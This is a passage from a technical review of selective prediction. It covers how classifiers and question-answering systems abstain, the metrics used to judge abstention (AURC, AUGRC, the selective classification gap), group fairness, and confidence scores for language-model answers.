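| ImageNet, five guesses, ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 88.5% | – |

In all 38 of their test runs, the error on the test half stayed below the calculated limit. However, their published limits are lower than the formula gives for 99.9% confidence. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, their figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 answered examples. With δ = 0.001, the formula then gives an upper limit of 1.3%, or 1.5% after the division by 13. They reported 0.99%, which corresponds to a confidence of roughly 88%. For the ImageNet result, the formula gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. The stated confidence therefore looks too high, but this does not affect the low error rates measured on the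 test halves.

### Networks trained to reject

Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a classifier trained to answer everything, and called joint training of the classifier and the selection rule the most challenging open question. Two years later they proposed SelectiveNet, a network that learns both at once. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes the network as a shared body that feeds three output layers, or heads. The prediction head gives the answer, and the selection head gives a number g(x) between 0 and 1 that determines whether to release it. The third head, which is discarded after training, learns the same task as the prediction head but from all the training examples, so that the shared body doesn't specialise in the easy ones.

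The prediction and selection heads learn by minimising the selective risk, which weights each example's loss by g(x). With this loss alone, the network could lower its risk by selecting only a few easy inputs, so the training objective also includes a penalty for coverage below a target.

Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, adds an abstention class to an ordinary classifier. Its loss function comes from a hypothetical horse race, as *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) notes. The network divides its money among the classes and may keep some in reserve. A bet on the correct class pays o times the stake, other bets lose, and the reserve is unchanged. Training maximises the average logarithm of the money left after each race.

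Suppose the payoff o is 2.2, the favourite wins with probability p, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other horses. If p is below 1/2.2, or 45%, the best strategy is to keep all the money in reserve. Above that point, the best reserve is o(1 − p)/(o − 1), which is 73% of the money for p = 0.6 and 18% for p = 0.9. The system abstains when the reserve is large. In this simple case, the ideal reserve shrinks as p rises, so it would put the inputs in the same order as the probability of the top class.

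*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) added an abstention class too, but trained the network on a blend of the true labels and its own earlier predictions. It compared the error rates on CIFAR-10 with those published for the other methods:

| Method | Error at 100% coverage | Error at 95% | Error at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 6.79% | 4.55% | 2.89% |
| Dropout sampling | 6.79% | 4.58% | 2.92% |
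| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 4.16% | 2.43% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 3.49% | 2.19% |
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05% | 3.37% | 1.93% |

All the networks trained to reject did better at reduced coverage, but the last two methods also made fewer errors with no abstention. Researchers later tested the selection mechanisms separately and found that the gains came from the special training, which had produced better classifiers, and not from the selection heads or abstention classes. Ignoring these outputs and ranking the same network's answers by its ordinary class scores gave better results at every coverage on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation.

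Figures from Traub and colleagues fit this finding. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss had a joint error rate of 6.4%, averaged over all coverage levels, when the reserve served as the score. With a score based on how evenly the network spread its probability over the classes, the average was 5.5%, about the same as for an ordinary network with the highest softmax probability. The reserve was not the better of the two scores on any of their six datasets. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because they tuned the payoff separately for each score.)

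### One number for the whole curve

To compare methods at a few coverage levels, as in the table above, one must choose the levels. In 2018 Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed summarising the whole risk–coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. With N test inputs, one can calculate AURC by averaging the selective risk over the coverage levels 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

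In the ten-question example, the selective risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 1/4, 1/3 and 2/5, and their average is 0.189. If all six right answers ranked above the four wrong ones, the risk would be zero up to 60% coverage and then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10. The average would be 0.113, the lowest possible for these answers. The difference, 0.076, is the excess AURC, which was designed to measure ranking alone.

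Traub and colleagues object to averaging the selective risk because they consider the joint error rate the right measure for judging a whole system. They average the joint rate instead and call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. For the ten questions, AUGRC is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)/10 = 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the best ordering.

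The two averages differ in how heavily they count an error at each position. A wrong answer at position r in the ranking affects every coverage level from r/N upwards. In the joint error rate it always adds 1/N. In the selective risk it adds 1/r at its own level, then 1/(r + 1), and so on, so an error near the top counts heavily while few answers share the denominator. The four wrong answers in the example contribute as follows:

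| Position of wrong answer | Contribution to AURC | Contribution to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.189 | 0.14 |

The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 inputs, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

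As a result, a system can have a better AURC than another even though it is less accurate and ranks its answers less well. Suppose two systems each give ten answers, ranked from most to least confident. System A's answers are one wrong, six right, then three wrong. System B, which has the better AURC, gives three right, three wrong, then right, wrong, right, wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
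| Accuracy at full coverage | 60% | 50% |
| AUROC | 75% | 72% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.358 | 0.302 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Largest coverage with at most 20% risk | 70% | 30% |

System A has the worse AURC because of one confident error. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, where a Deep Gamblers network had higher accuracy and better ranking than a network with dropout sampling but a worse AURC. Most of the increase in AURC came from four confident errors out of 446. The most confident errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the dataset. Across their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

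AUROC doesn't give the first places in the ranking so much weight, but it ignores how accurate the classifier is. In the ten-question example there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right one ranks higher in 20 of them, so AUROC is 83%. A system with 99% accuracy could have the same AUROC and would be far more useful. AUROC is also a poor guide to how many right answers one has to discard to catch the wrong ones. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 test, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 19 to 1. AUROC was 93%, but a search for errors among the least confident answers had an average precision of only 43%, so many of the answers it flagged were right.

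Excess AURC doesn't isolate ranking either, since later studies found that it still depends on accuracy. AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking in a way that one can take apart. For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The first term comes from imperfect ranking and the second would remain with perfect ranking. It follows that higher accuracy or a higher AUROC always lowers AUGRC if the other stays the same. (For the ten questions the formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.14, because with so few inputs the steps between coverage levels are large.)

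All of these averages include coverage levels at which nobody would run the system. They are suitable for comparing methods whose use is not yet known. For a hospital that accepts at most 5% wrong diagnoses, the right figure is the coverage at 5% risk, measured on its own kind of patients. The choice of risk limit can reverse the comparison between systems A and B. At a limit of 20%, system A answers more than twice as many questions as system B, but at 10%, system B answers 30% and system A answers none. Traub and colleagues accept a fixed operating point when the application determines one, and suggest averaging over part of the curve when the application only rules out some levels.

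### The gap to the ideal curve

Readers can't tell from a summary number why a system falls short. Rabanser and Papernot compared the accuracy at each coverage c with the upper limit described earlier, which is 1 up to coverage a and a/c beyond it. They call the difference the selective classification gap, Δ(c). In the ten-question example, the gap is 17 percentage points at 60% coverage and zero at 80%. Its average over all ten coverage levels is 0.076, the same as the excess AURC.

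Let η(x) be the true probability that the classifier's answer to x is right. Let A be the set of inputs the system answers at coverage c, and A* an equally large set with the highest values of η. The gap then splits into two parts:

Δ(c) = (upper limit − average η on A*) + (average η on A* − average η on A)

The second part is the ranking error, the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs. A better score can remove it. The first part remains even with a perfect ranking by η, and Rabanser and Papernot trace it to noise and to the limits of the classifier. In Chow's example with two normal distributions, the system uses the true probabilities, so it has no ranking error. Yet at 79.5% coverage it gets 9.7% of its answers wrong, while the upper limit on accuracy is 100%. The measurement doesn't show which of the ambiguous inputs the system will get wrong, so the 9.7-point gap can't be closed.

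They prove that the gap is at most the sum of the five terms in their full decomposition: noise in the labels, approximation error from a classifier that is too simple, ranking error, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the inputs. The chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples.

However, the theorem doesn't hold with their printed definition of approximation error. Suppose every input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.3 and the classifier always answers "1". At 30% coverage, the upper limit is 100% and the accuracy is 30%, a gap of 70 points. Noise accounts for 30 points, and the printed formulas give zero for both approximation and ranking. The other 40 points are accounted for if approximation error is defined as the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier, which would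 always answer "0". The five causes are still a useful checklist, but the formula doesn't divide the gap exactly among them.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the set A or any part of the gap. Temperature scaling can reorder some inputs, though such swaps are rare. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes and two inputs, one with logits of −2, −3 and −3 and the other with logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. Their scores are 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing all the logits by 3 changes the scores to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. This happens because the division shifts probability from the top class to the others, and the shift is larger for the first input, where both other logits are moderately below the top one, than for the second, where one is close and one is far below. Histogram binning, another calibration method, can make the ranking worse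 because it replaces all the scores in a range with one value and so removes the order within that range.

Reducing the ranking error requires a score that orders the inputs differently. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) examines the approach that takes the least effort, which is to replace an existing classifier's confidence score without retraining or modifying the classifier.

Rabanser and Papernot tested methods that require more computation on CIFAR-100, using three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training narrowed it slightly, and averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed it most. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small additional network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's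 own confidence does, the confidence score omits usable information. The additional network improved little on the ordinary softmax score on CIFAR-10, but did substantially better on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of car models. It added little to the averaged networks.

In a small test with language models, Rabanser and Papernot gave multiple-choice questions to two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and used the probability of the first answer token as the score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moving from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and lowered the excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the most disagreement about the answers. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this contrast to noise, but some of it may reflect differences in accuracy, which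 also affects excess AURC.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

The measures so far average over a whole population. Jones and colleagues also studied why abstention helps some groups less than others. They chose datasets in which a feature usually accompanies the correct label but does not determine it. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network trained on X-rays can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. Detection matters most for these patients, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

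Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which equals the confidence score when the answer is right and the negative of that score when it is wrong. They rescale the score so that it is zero when a two-class network is completely unsure. At threshold t, the system answers correctly on inputs with margins of at least t, answers wrongly on those with margins at or below −t, and abstains on the rest. Raising the threshold removes both right and wrong answers from the middle of the distribution, leaving the two tails. Accuracy rises only if this removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

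Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 1, 0.25 and −0.25. The same threshold then has very different effects:

| Mean margin of group | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The group that starts below 50% gets worse. The middle group improves, but its gap with the best group grows from 24 to 27 points, and the system answers fewer of its inputs. Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a margin distribution is symmetric, whether accuracy steadily rises or falls depends only on the accuracy at full coverage and on whether the left side of the distribution meets a shape condition, as the normal distribution does. Real margin distributions need not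 be symmetric, and on three of the five datasets the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

To judge whether abstention was treating groups unequally, they built a reference system. At each threshold, it keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real system, but draws them at random from all the right and all the wrong answers, regardless of group. If a threshold keeps 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, a group with ten of each would keep nine right and five wrong in the reference, and its accuracy would rise from 50% to 64%. The real systems did substantially worse than the reference for the group with the lowest accuracy. Confidence from dropout sampling gave similar results, so the problem was not limited to the softmax score.

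One remedy changes the classifier but not the selection rule. In tests, Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss, gave the groups similar accuracy at full coverage. Abstention then raised the accuracy of every group. But the method requires a group label for each training example, and such labels often don't exist.

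## Question answering systems that decide when to answer, 2007–2022

In 2007 IBM began building Watson, a computer system to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer to a $400 clue adds $400 to the player's score, a wrong one subtracts $400, and staying silent leaves the score unchanged. Compared with a right answer, silence leaves the player $400 worse off and a wrong answer $800 worse off, so Chow's rule applies with d = 1/2. To maximize the expected score, a player should answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

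### Watson's precision curve

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson* that IBM judged Watson by plotting its precision (selective accuracy) against the percentage of questions it answered (coverage). To show what a confidence score contributes, they compare two imaginary systems that both get 40% of the questions right when they answer everything. One ranks all its right answers above its wrong ones. If it answers only the half it is most confident about, 80% of those answers are right, the highest precision possible at that coverage (0.4/0.5). The other system's scores are unrelated to correctness, so its precision stays at 40% however few questions it answers.

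For a human standard, they analysed the winners of nearly 2,000 past games, including Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row:

| Player or system | Questions answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's previous system, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| IBM's previous system, all answers | 100% | 13% |
| Typical winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings | 62% | 92% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% |
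| Watson, 2010 | 70% | 85% |

The human and machine figures are not strictly comparable. A contestant's percentage covers only the clues where they beat two opponents to the buzzer, while IBM measured Watson's precision without opponents.

IBM tried two simple systems early on, and they had opposite weaknesses. One used a text search engine and treated the engine's scores as confidence. It was the more accurate of the two when they had to answer every question, but its accuracy barely rose when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. The other searched a database for the people and places in the clue. Its confidence was more informative when it found a match, but it could handle few of the questions.

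Watson combined many such methods and learned from past questions how far to trust each one:

1. It searched its stored texts and databases and drew up several hundred candidate answers.
2. Some quick checks, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, cut the list to about 100.
3. It looked for further evidence on each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated that evidence.
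4. It merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores.
5. A model trained on questions with known answers turned the scores into a ranking and estimated the probability that the top answer was right.

The answer to one clue was the person who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." The programs that compared words scored "Ford" and "Nixon" almost equally. A program that analysed the grammar scored "Nixon" higher, because Nixon was the person pardoned. No single program had to be reliable, because the trained model could give more weight to scores that had predicted right answers in the past. It also used different weights for different kinds of question, such as puzzles.

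Confidence scores could only rank the candidates already on the list. For about 15% of the questions, the right answer was not among the top 250.

Watson varied its confidence threshold during a match, because maximising the expected score is not the same as winning. According to *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by Ferrucci, it raised the threshold when it was ahead and lowered it when it was behind. Watson beat Jennings and another champion on television in February 2011. Its most famous mistake came in the final round, where every player has to answer. In the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto" with a confidence of 14%, which was too low for it to have answered in an ordinary round. Its next choices were Chicago at 11% and Omaha at 10%.

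In Quizbowl, a competition popular in American schools and universities, players may interrupt the question at any word, whereas *Jeopardy!* players must wait until the host has finished reading the clue. Quizbowl clues go from obscure to easy, so abstaining means waiting for more information. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, built a system with a guesser, which proposes an answer as the question unfolds, and a buzzer, which decides whether to give it. A fixed threshold on the guesser's highest probability made the system buzz far too early. They replaced it with a neural network that used the ten highest scores, the gaps between them and their recent changes. If the leading answer keeps changing, it is less likely to be right, even when its score is high. The system's estimated chance of answering correctly before an average human player was 1.3% with the threshold,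 30.2% with the better of the two networks they tried, and 50.2% with a perfect buzzer and the same guesser.

### Questions without an answer

In SQuAD, a dataset from Stanford University, a system reads a paragraph and a question and marks the words in the paragraph that answer it. Every question in the first version had an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 questions that their paragraphs did not answer, to create SQuAD 2.0. Paid workers wrote these questions on the paragraph's topic and made sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is the Act.

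On an unanswerable question, a system scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for any answer. About half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that always abstained scored 48.9%. The best model they tested scored 66.3% and humans scored 89.5%. (These are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer.)

Recognizing that a paragraph doesn't answer a question resembles selective prediction, but a system earns credit for abstaining only when the question is unanswerable. On an answerable question, an abstention and a completely wrong answer both score zero, so the system gains nothing by withholding an answer that is probably wrong.

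Whether a question is answerable can also depend on the document paired with it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages from two datasets. Some had answers elsewhere on the web, but the dataset had supplied the wrong article. Others were too vague or rested on a false premise. A better article would help only with the first kind.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether low confidence could identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They used a model trained only on answerable questions and chose the threshold that gave the best score. The model responded correctly to 53.1% of the questions, hardly better than always abstaining.

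### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

In their main experiment, Kamath and colleagues studied what happens when users ask questions unlike those in the training data. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on the first version of SQuAD, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a dataset not used in training. They did this with five datasets, made from sources such as news articles, trivia sites and search queries, and every question in them had an answer. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

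They compared the highest softmax probability with a second model that predicted whether BERT's answer was right. This second model, which they called a calibrator, was a random forest, an average of many decision trees. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. To train it, they ran BERT on 1,600 further SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a second dataset, different from the unseen one, and marked each answer right or wrong. Another version learned from SQuAD alone, with the same total number of questions. These are the averages over all 20 ways to choose the second dataset and the unseen one:

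| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Random forest, trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Random forest, trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT answered 59.9% of the mixture correctly, so with a perfect ranking of its answers by confidence it could have answered 0.599/0.8 = 74.9% of the questions at 80% accuracy. The better forest closed less than a third of the gap between the softmax score and this limit. The questions from the second dataset helped more when used to train the forest than when used to train BERT. When Kamath and colleagues added them to BERT's training data and used the softmax score, coverage at 80% accuracy was 51.8%.

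The softmax score did badly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the unseen datasets. To reject enough wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, a single threshold has to be so high that it also rejects many right answers to familiar ones. Judging by the published averages, at 80% accuracy the softmax threshold accepted about 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the unfamiliar ones, while the better forest accepted about 76% and 36%. Almost all the extra coverage therefore came from SQuAD questions that the softmax threshold had rejected.

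The forest had almost no advantage when the test questions were all from SQuAD or all from an unseen dataset, because overconfidence on all the questions does not necessarily change how the model ranks them by confidence.

The forest may have worked partly by recognising where a question came from. Without passage length as an input, which differs greatly between datasets, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. But detecting and rejecting unfamiliar questions would not have been enough. When Kamath and colleagues ranked questions by how likely they were to come from SQuAD, coverage was only 37.9%, because BERT could answer many of the unfamiliar questions.

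The forest beat the softmax score for every pair of datasets, but the gain was larger when the second dataset resembled the unseen one. It was largest between two datasets that both used snippets from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If developers can get examples of the questions that users will ask, they should use them to train the question answering model rather than the forest. This gave an average AURC of 16.4%, compared with 17.9% for training the forest.

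### Does a more elaborate score help?

*The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared the softmax score with the variance over repeated runs with dropout, on tasks with only two or three labels, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The variance did worse in almost every test and needed at least 20 runs to come close. Kamath and colleagues had found the same weakness in question answering, where the variance gave only 24.5% coverage at 80% accuracy. Using the average probability over 30 runs instead gave 57.5% coverage, slightly better than the forest without dropout, but took 30 times the computation.

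Xin and colleagues also found that more accurate models ranked their answers better. They measured the share of all pairs of inputs in which a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one. On one dataset this share was 9.0% for an older type of network and 1.2% for BERT. The share depends partly on accuracy, although they treated it as independent, because a model with few errors has few pairs that could be in the wrong order. For a model with accuracy a, the share equals a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC). Solving for AUROC with their accuracy figures gives about 62% for the older network and 85% for BERT, so BERT did rank its answers better.

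They then tried to improve the ranking during training. Whenever a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one in the same batch, they added the squared difference in confidence, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. If the wrong answer had 0.9 and the right one 0.7, the penalty was 0.04 times the constant. They reported that this lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve by about 10% without reducing accuracy. That figure is based on the better of two versions of the method in each test. In their results, the simpler version alone gave an average reduction of 8% to 9%.

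Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks in IID, OOD, and Adversarial*, made a broader comparison. They used 17 datasets for three tasks and tested BERT on data like its training data, on other datasets and on adversarial examples, which their makers had designed to mislead models. Each figure below is an AURC in percent, and lower is better:

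| Task and test data | Softmax | Average over 30 dropout runs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, same dataset | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Question answering, other datasets | 46.7 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| Question answering, adversarial | 33.7 | 33.1 | 33.3 |
| Duplicate questions, same dataset | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Duplicate questions, other datasets | 31.7 | 23.6 | 31.1 |
| Duplicate questions, adversarial | 60.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
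| Sentence entailment, same dataset | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Sentence entailment, other datasets | 16.5 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| Sentence entailment, adversarial | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

They concluded that no method was consistently and considerably better than the softmax score. They also wrote that every alternative did worse than softmax on adversarial data, but their figures for question answering show small improvements. The most complex method used a second BERT model, which took the whole text as input and predicted whether the first model was right. This method was usually much worse, with an AURC of 14.7% on SQuAD.

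The forest did best on a dataset of entailment between lines of dialogue, where it lowered AURC from 7.4% to 3.9%. BERT was right more than 90% of the time when it predicted "entailment" or "contradiction", but only 76% when it predicted "neutral". The forest received the predicted label as a feature, so it could learn to assign lower confidence to "neutral" predictions.

The small gains on unfamiliar questions are consistent with the larger ones that Kamath and colleagues reported. Varshney and colleagues trained their forests only on data like BERT's own training data, and they tested familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. Kamath and colleagues also found little advantage without a mixture of the two. In both studies, the forest helped most when it could separate groups of answers that had the same softmax probability but different accuracy.

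### Trying again after abstaining

A system that abstains can pass the question to a better one. Xin and colleagues ran a small network on every input and sent the inputs on which it had low confidence to BERT, which needed about 100,000 times as much computation. For the same total computation, this gave higher accuracy than sending inputs to BERT at random.

In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) instead let a question answering system try again. In one method, the system answered ten paraphrases of the question and averaged the confidence it gave to each answer. In another, a second model estimated how likely each of the system's ten best answers was to be right. The system then combined this estimate with its original confidence and answered if the result was above the threshold.

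Any system can answer more questions if its threshold is lower, so Varshney and Baral compared the methods at equal coverage. On SQuAD with a threshold of 0.54, the original system answered 62.6% of the questions. Re-examining its ten best answers raised this to 72.4%, and 21.8% of all the released answers were wrong. Lowering the original threshold to reach the same coverage would have made 22.6% of them wrong, so the gain was only 0.8 percentage points. Varshney and Baral report a "total risk improvement" of 21.81, but that figure adds up the gains at 51 thresholds, which average about 0.4 points. They also used a very small version of BERT to leave room for improvement.

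A second attempt can still correct a wrong answer, which a better confidence score cannot do. At a threshold of 0.5, the system abstained from 3,411 SQuAD questions and then answered 1,110 of them on the second attempt. For 186 of these, it changed its original answer, which raised the number of correct answers among them from 87 to 116.

In a third method, the system showed a person its two best answers whenever it would have abstained. With a threshold of 0.8, the system gave no right answer for 26.3% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 34.2% when it always gave one answer. The 26.3% figure assumes that the person always recognises the right answer when it is one of the two.

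### A list of answers and a string to match

All these question answering systems chose from a finite set of answers. Watson made a list of candidates for each clue, and the Quizbowl system chose from thousands of names, nearly all of them titles of Wikipedia pages. A SQuAD model chooses a run of consecutive words from the passage, and a 100-word passage has 5,050 such runs. The model gives every possible answer a probability, so a confidence score is available without extra computation. But one answer can appear under several names, so Watson merged its candidates before estimating its confidence.

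Grading was also simple. A program counted the system's answer as right if its words matched one of the reference answers. This was cheap and repeatable, but it sometimes marked correct answers wrong. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 high-confidence errors on TriviaQA and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or differed from the reference only in where they began or ended. The same was true of 34 out of 100 on HotpotQA. Grading mistakes among the most confident answers are especially damaging to AURC.

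The grading rule affected calibration too. BERT at first seemed underconfident on SQuAD because it was trained on one reference answer per question but graded against several. When Kamath and colleagues graded it against only one, its probabilities were well calibrated.

A language model that writes its own answers, rather than choosing from a list, can word the same answer in many ways. Each wording has only a small probability, and exact matching would count most of them as wrong.

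## Finding a confidence score for free-form answers, 2022–2026

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. This number takes almost no extra computation and could replace a classifier's softmax score, but it measures how likely the model was to write those exact words. It can therefore be low for a long answer or one with many possible wordings, even if nearly all the probability goes to answers that state the same facts.

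Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model could write any of four texts:

| Text | Tokens | Probability | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It's Canberra | 3 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 6 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.90, but no single wording of that answer has more than 0.40. On another question, it might give 0.60 to one wording of a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.50 on the probability of a single wording would then release the wrong answer and hold back the right one.

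Length has a similar effect. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has 0.12. The usual fix, length normalisation, replaces the product with the geometric mean, which is 0.9 for both. But it doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings, so "Canberra" still gets three different scores in the last column of the table. It can also hide uncertainty about a single important token. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains a one-token date with a probability of 0.3 and nine filler tokens with 0.99 each. The geometric mean is 0.88, although the date is probably wrong. The product, 0.27, is the better guide here.

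Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that length normalisation means assuming long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a word or a short phrase.

The main replacements for text probability differ in how much extra work they need for each question and how much of the model one must be able to see:

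| Confidence score | Extra work per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | One short run | Probability of the next token |
| Confidence stated in words | A few more words | Text only |
| Agreement among samples | Several more answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and a comparison of their meanings | Text only, or text and token probabilities |
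| Probe on hidden states | Almost none, after training on labelled answers | The model's internal activations |

### Asking the model whether it is right

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problems of wording and length, because each option is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated on such questions, and they used this to score free-form answers. Their method, P(True), works as follows:

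1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt repeats the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" is the confidence score.

The largest model they tested had 52 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, its scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration more than ranking. It also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers for comparison before asking about one of them, though this gain was smaller for code and for maths problems with written-out solutions.

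P(True) relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer, so a model that has learned a common misconception may give it as an answer and then judge that answer to be true. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Each model chose an answer by its length-normalised likelihood and then judged whether it was correct.

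On ARC-Challenge, the self-check raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 56% to 89%. On TruthfulQA, the same model rose only from 59% to 67%, and two other models got worse. TinyLlama fell from 56% to 36%, which means it usually gave wrong answers a higher chance of being true than right ones. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55% with one version of the TruthfulQA check and 62% with another, compared with 61% for likelihood alone.

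Some of the gain on ARC-Challenge comes from comparison with a weak baseline, whose AUROC of 56% is hardly better than guessing. Likelihood without length normalisation was often a stronger score, and on TruthfulQA it often beat the self-check. Phalod's questions were also multiple choice, so the models were judging options written by someone else. Kadavath and colleagues suspected that this is easier for models than judging their own text.

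A user who sees only a model's text can ask it to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. Terven and colleagues summarise experiments by Xiong and colleagues in which the stated figures were often too high and different ways of asking for them helped unevenly. Figures that are all too high could still rank the answers well, but if a model gives "95%" for about half of its answers, no threshold can separate right from wrong within that half. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), withholding answers by stated confidence raised accuracy at first, but the gains levelled off. A score trained on agreement between answers, without any labels, gave much larger gains across the whole range of abstention rates.

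Stated confidence may also predict whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this choice, even after controlling for token probabilities. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in ordinary models, but not consistently in four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

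### Agreement among samples

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They call wrong answers that vary arbitrarily "confabulations".

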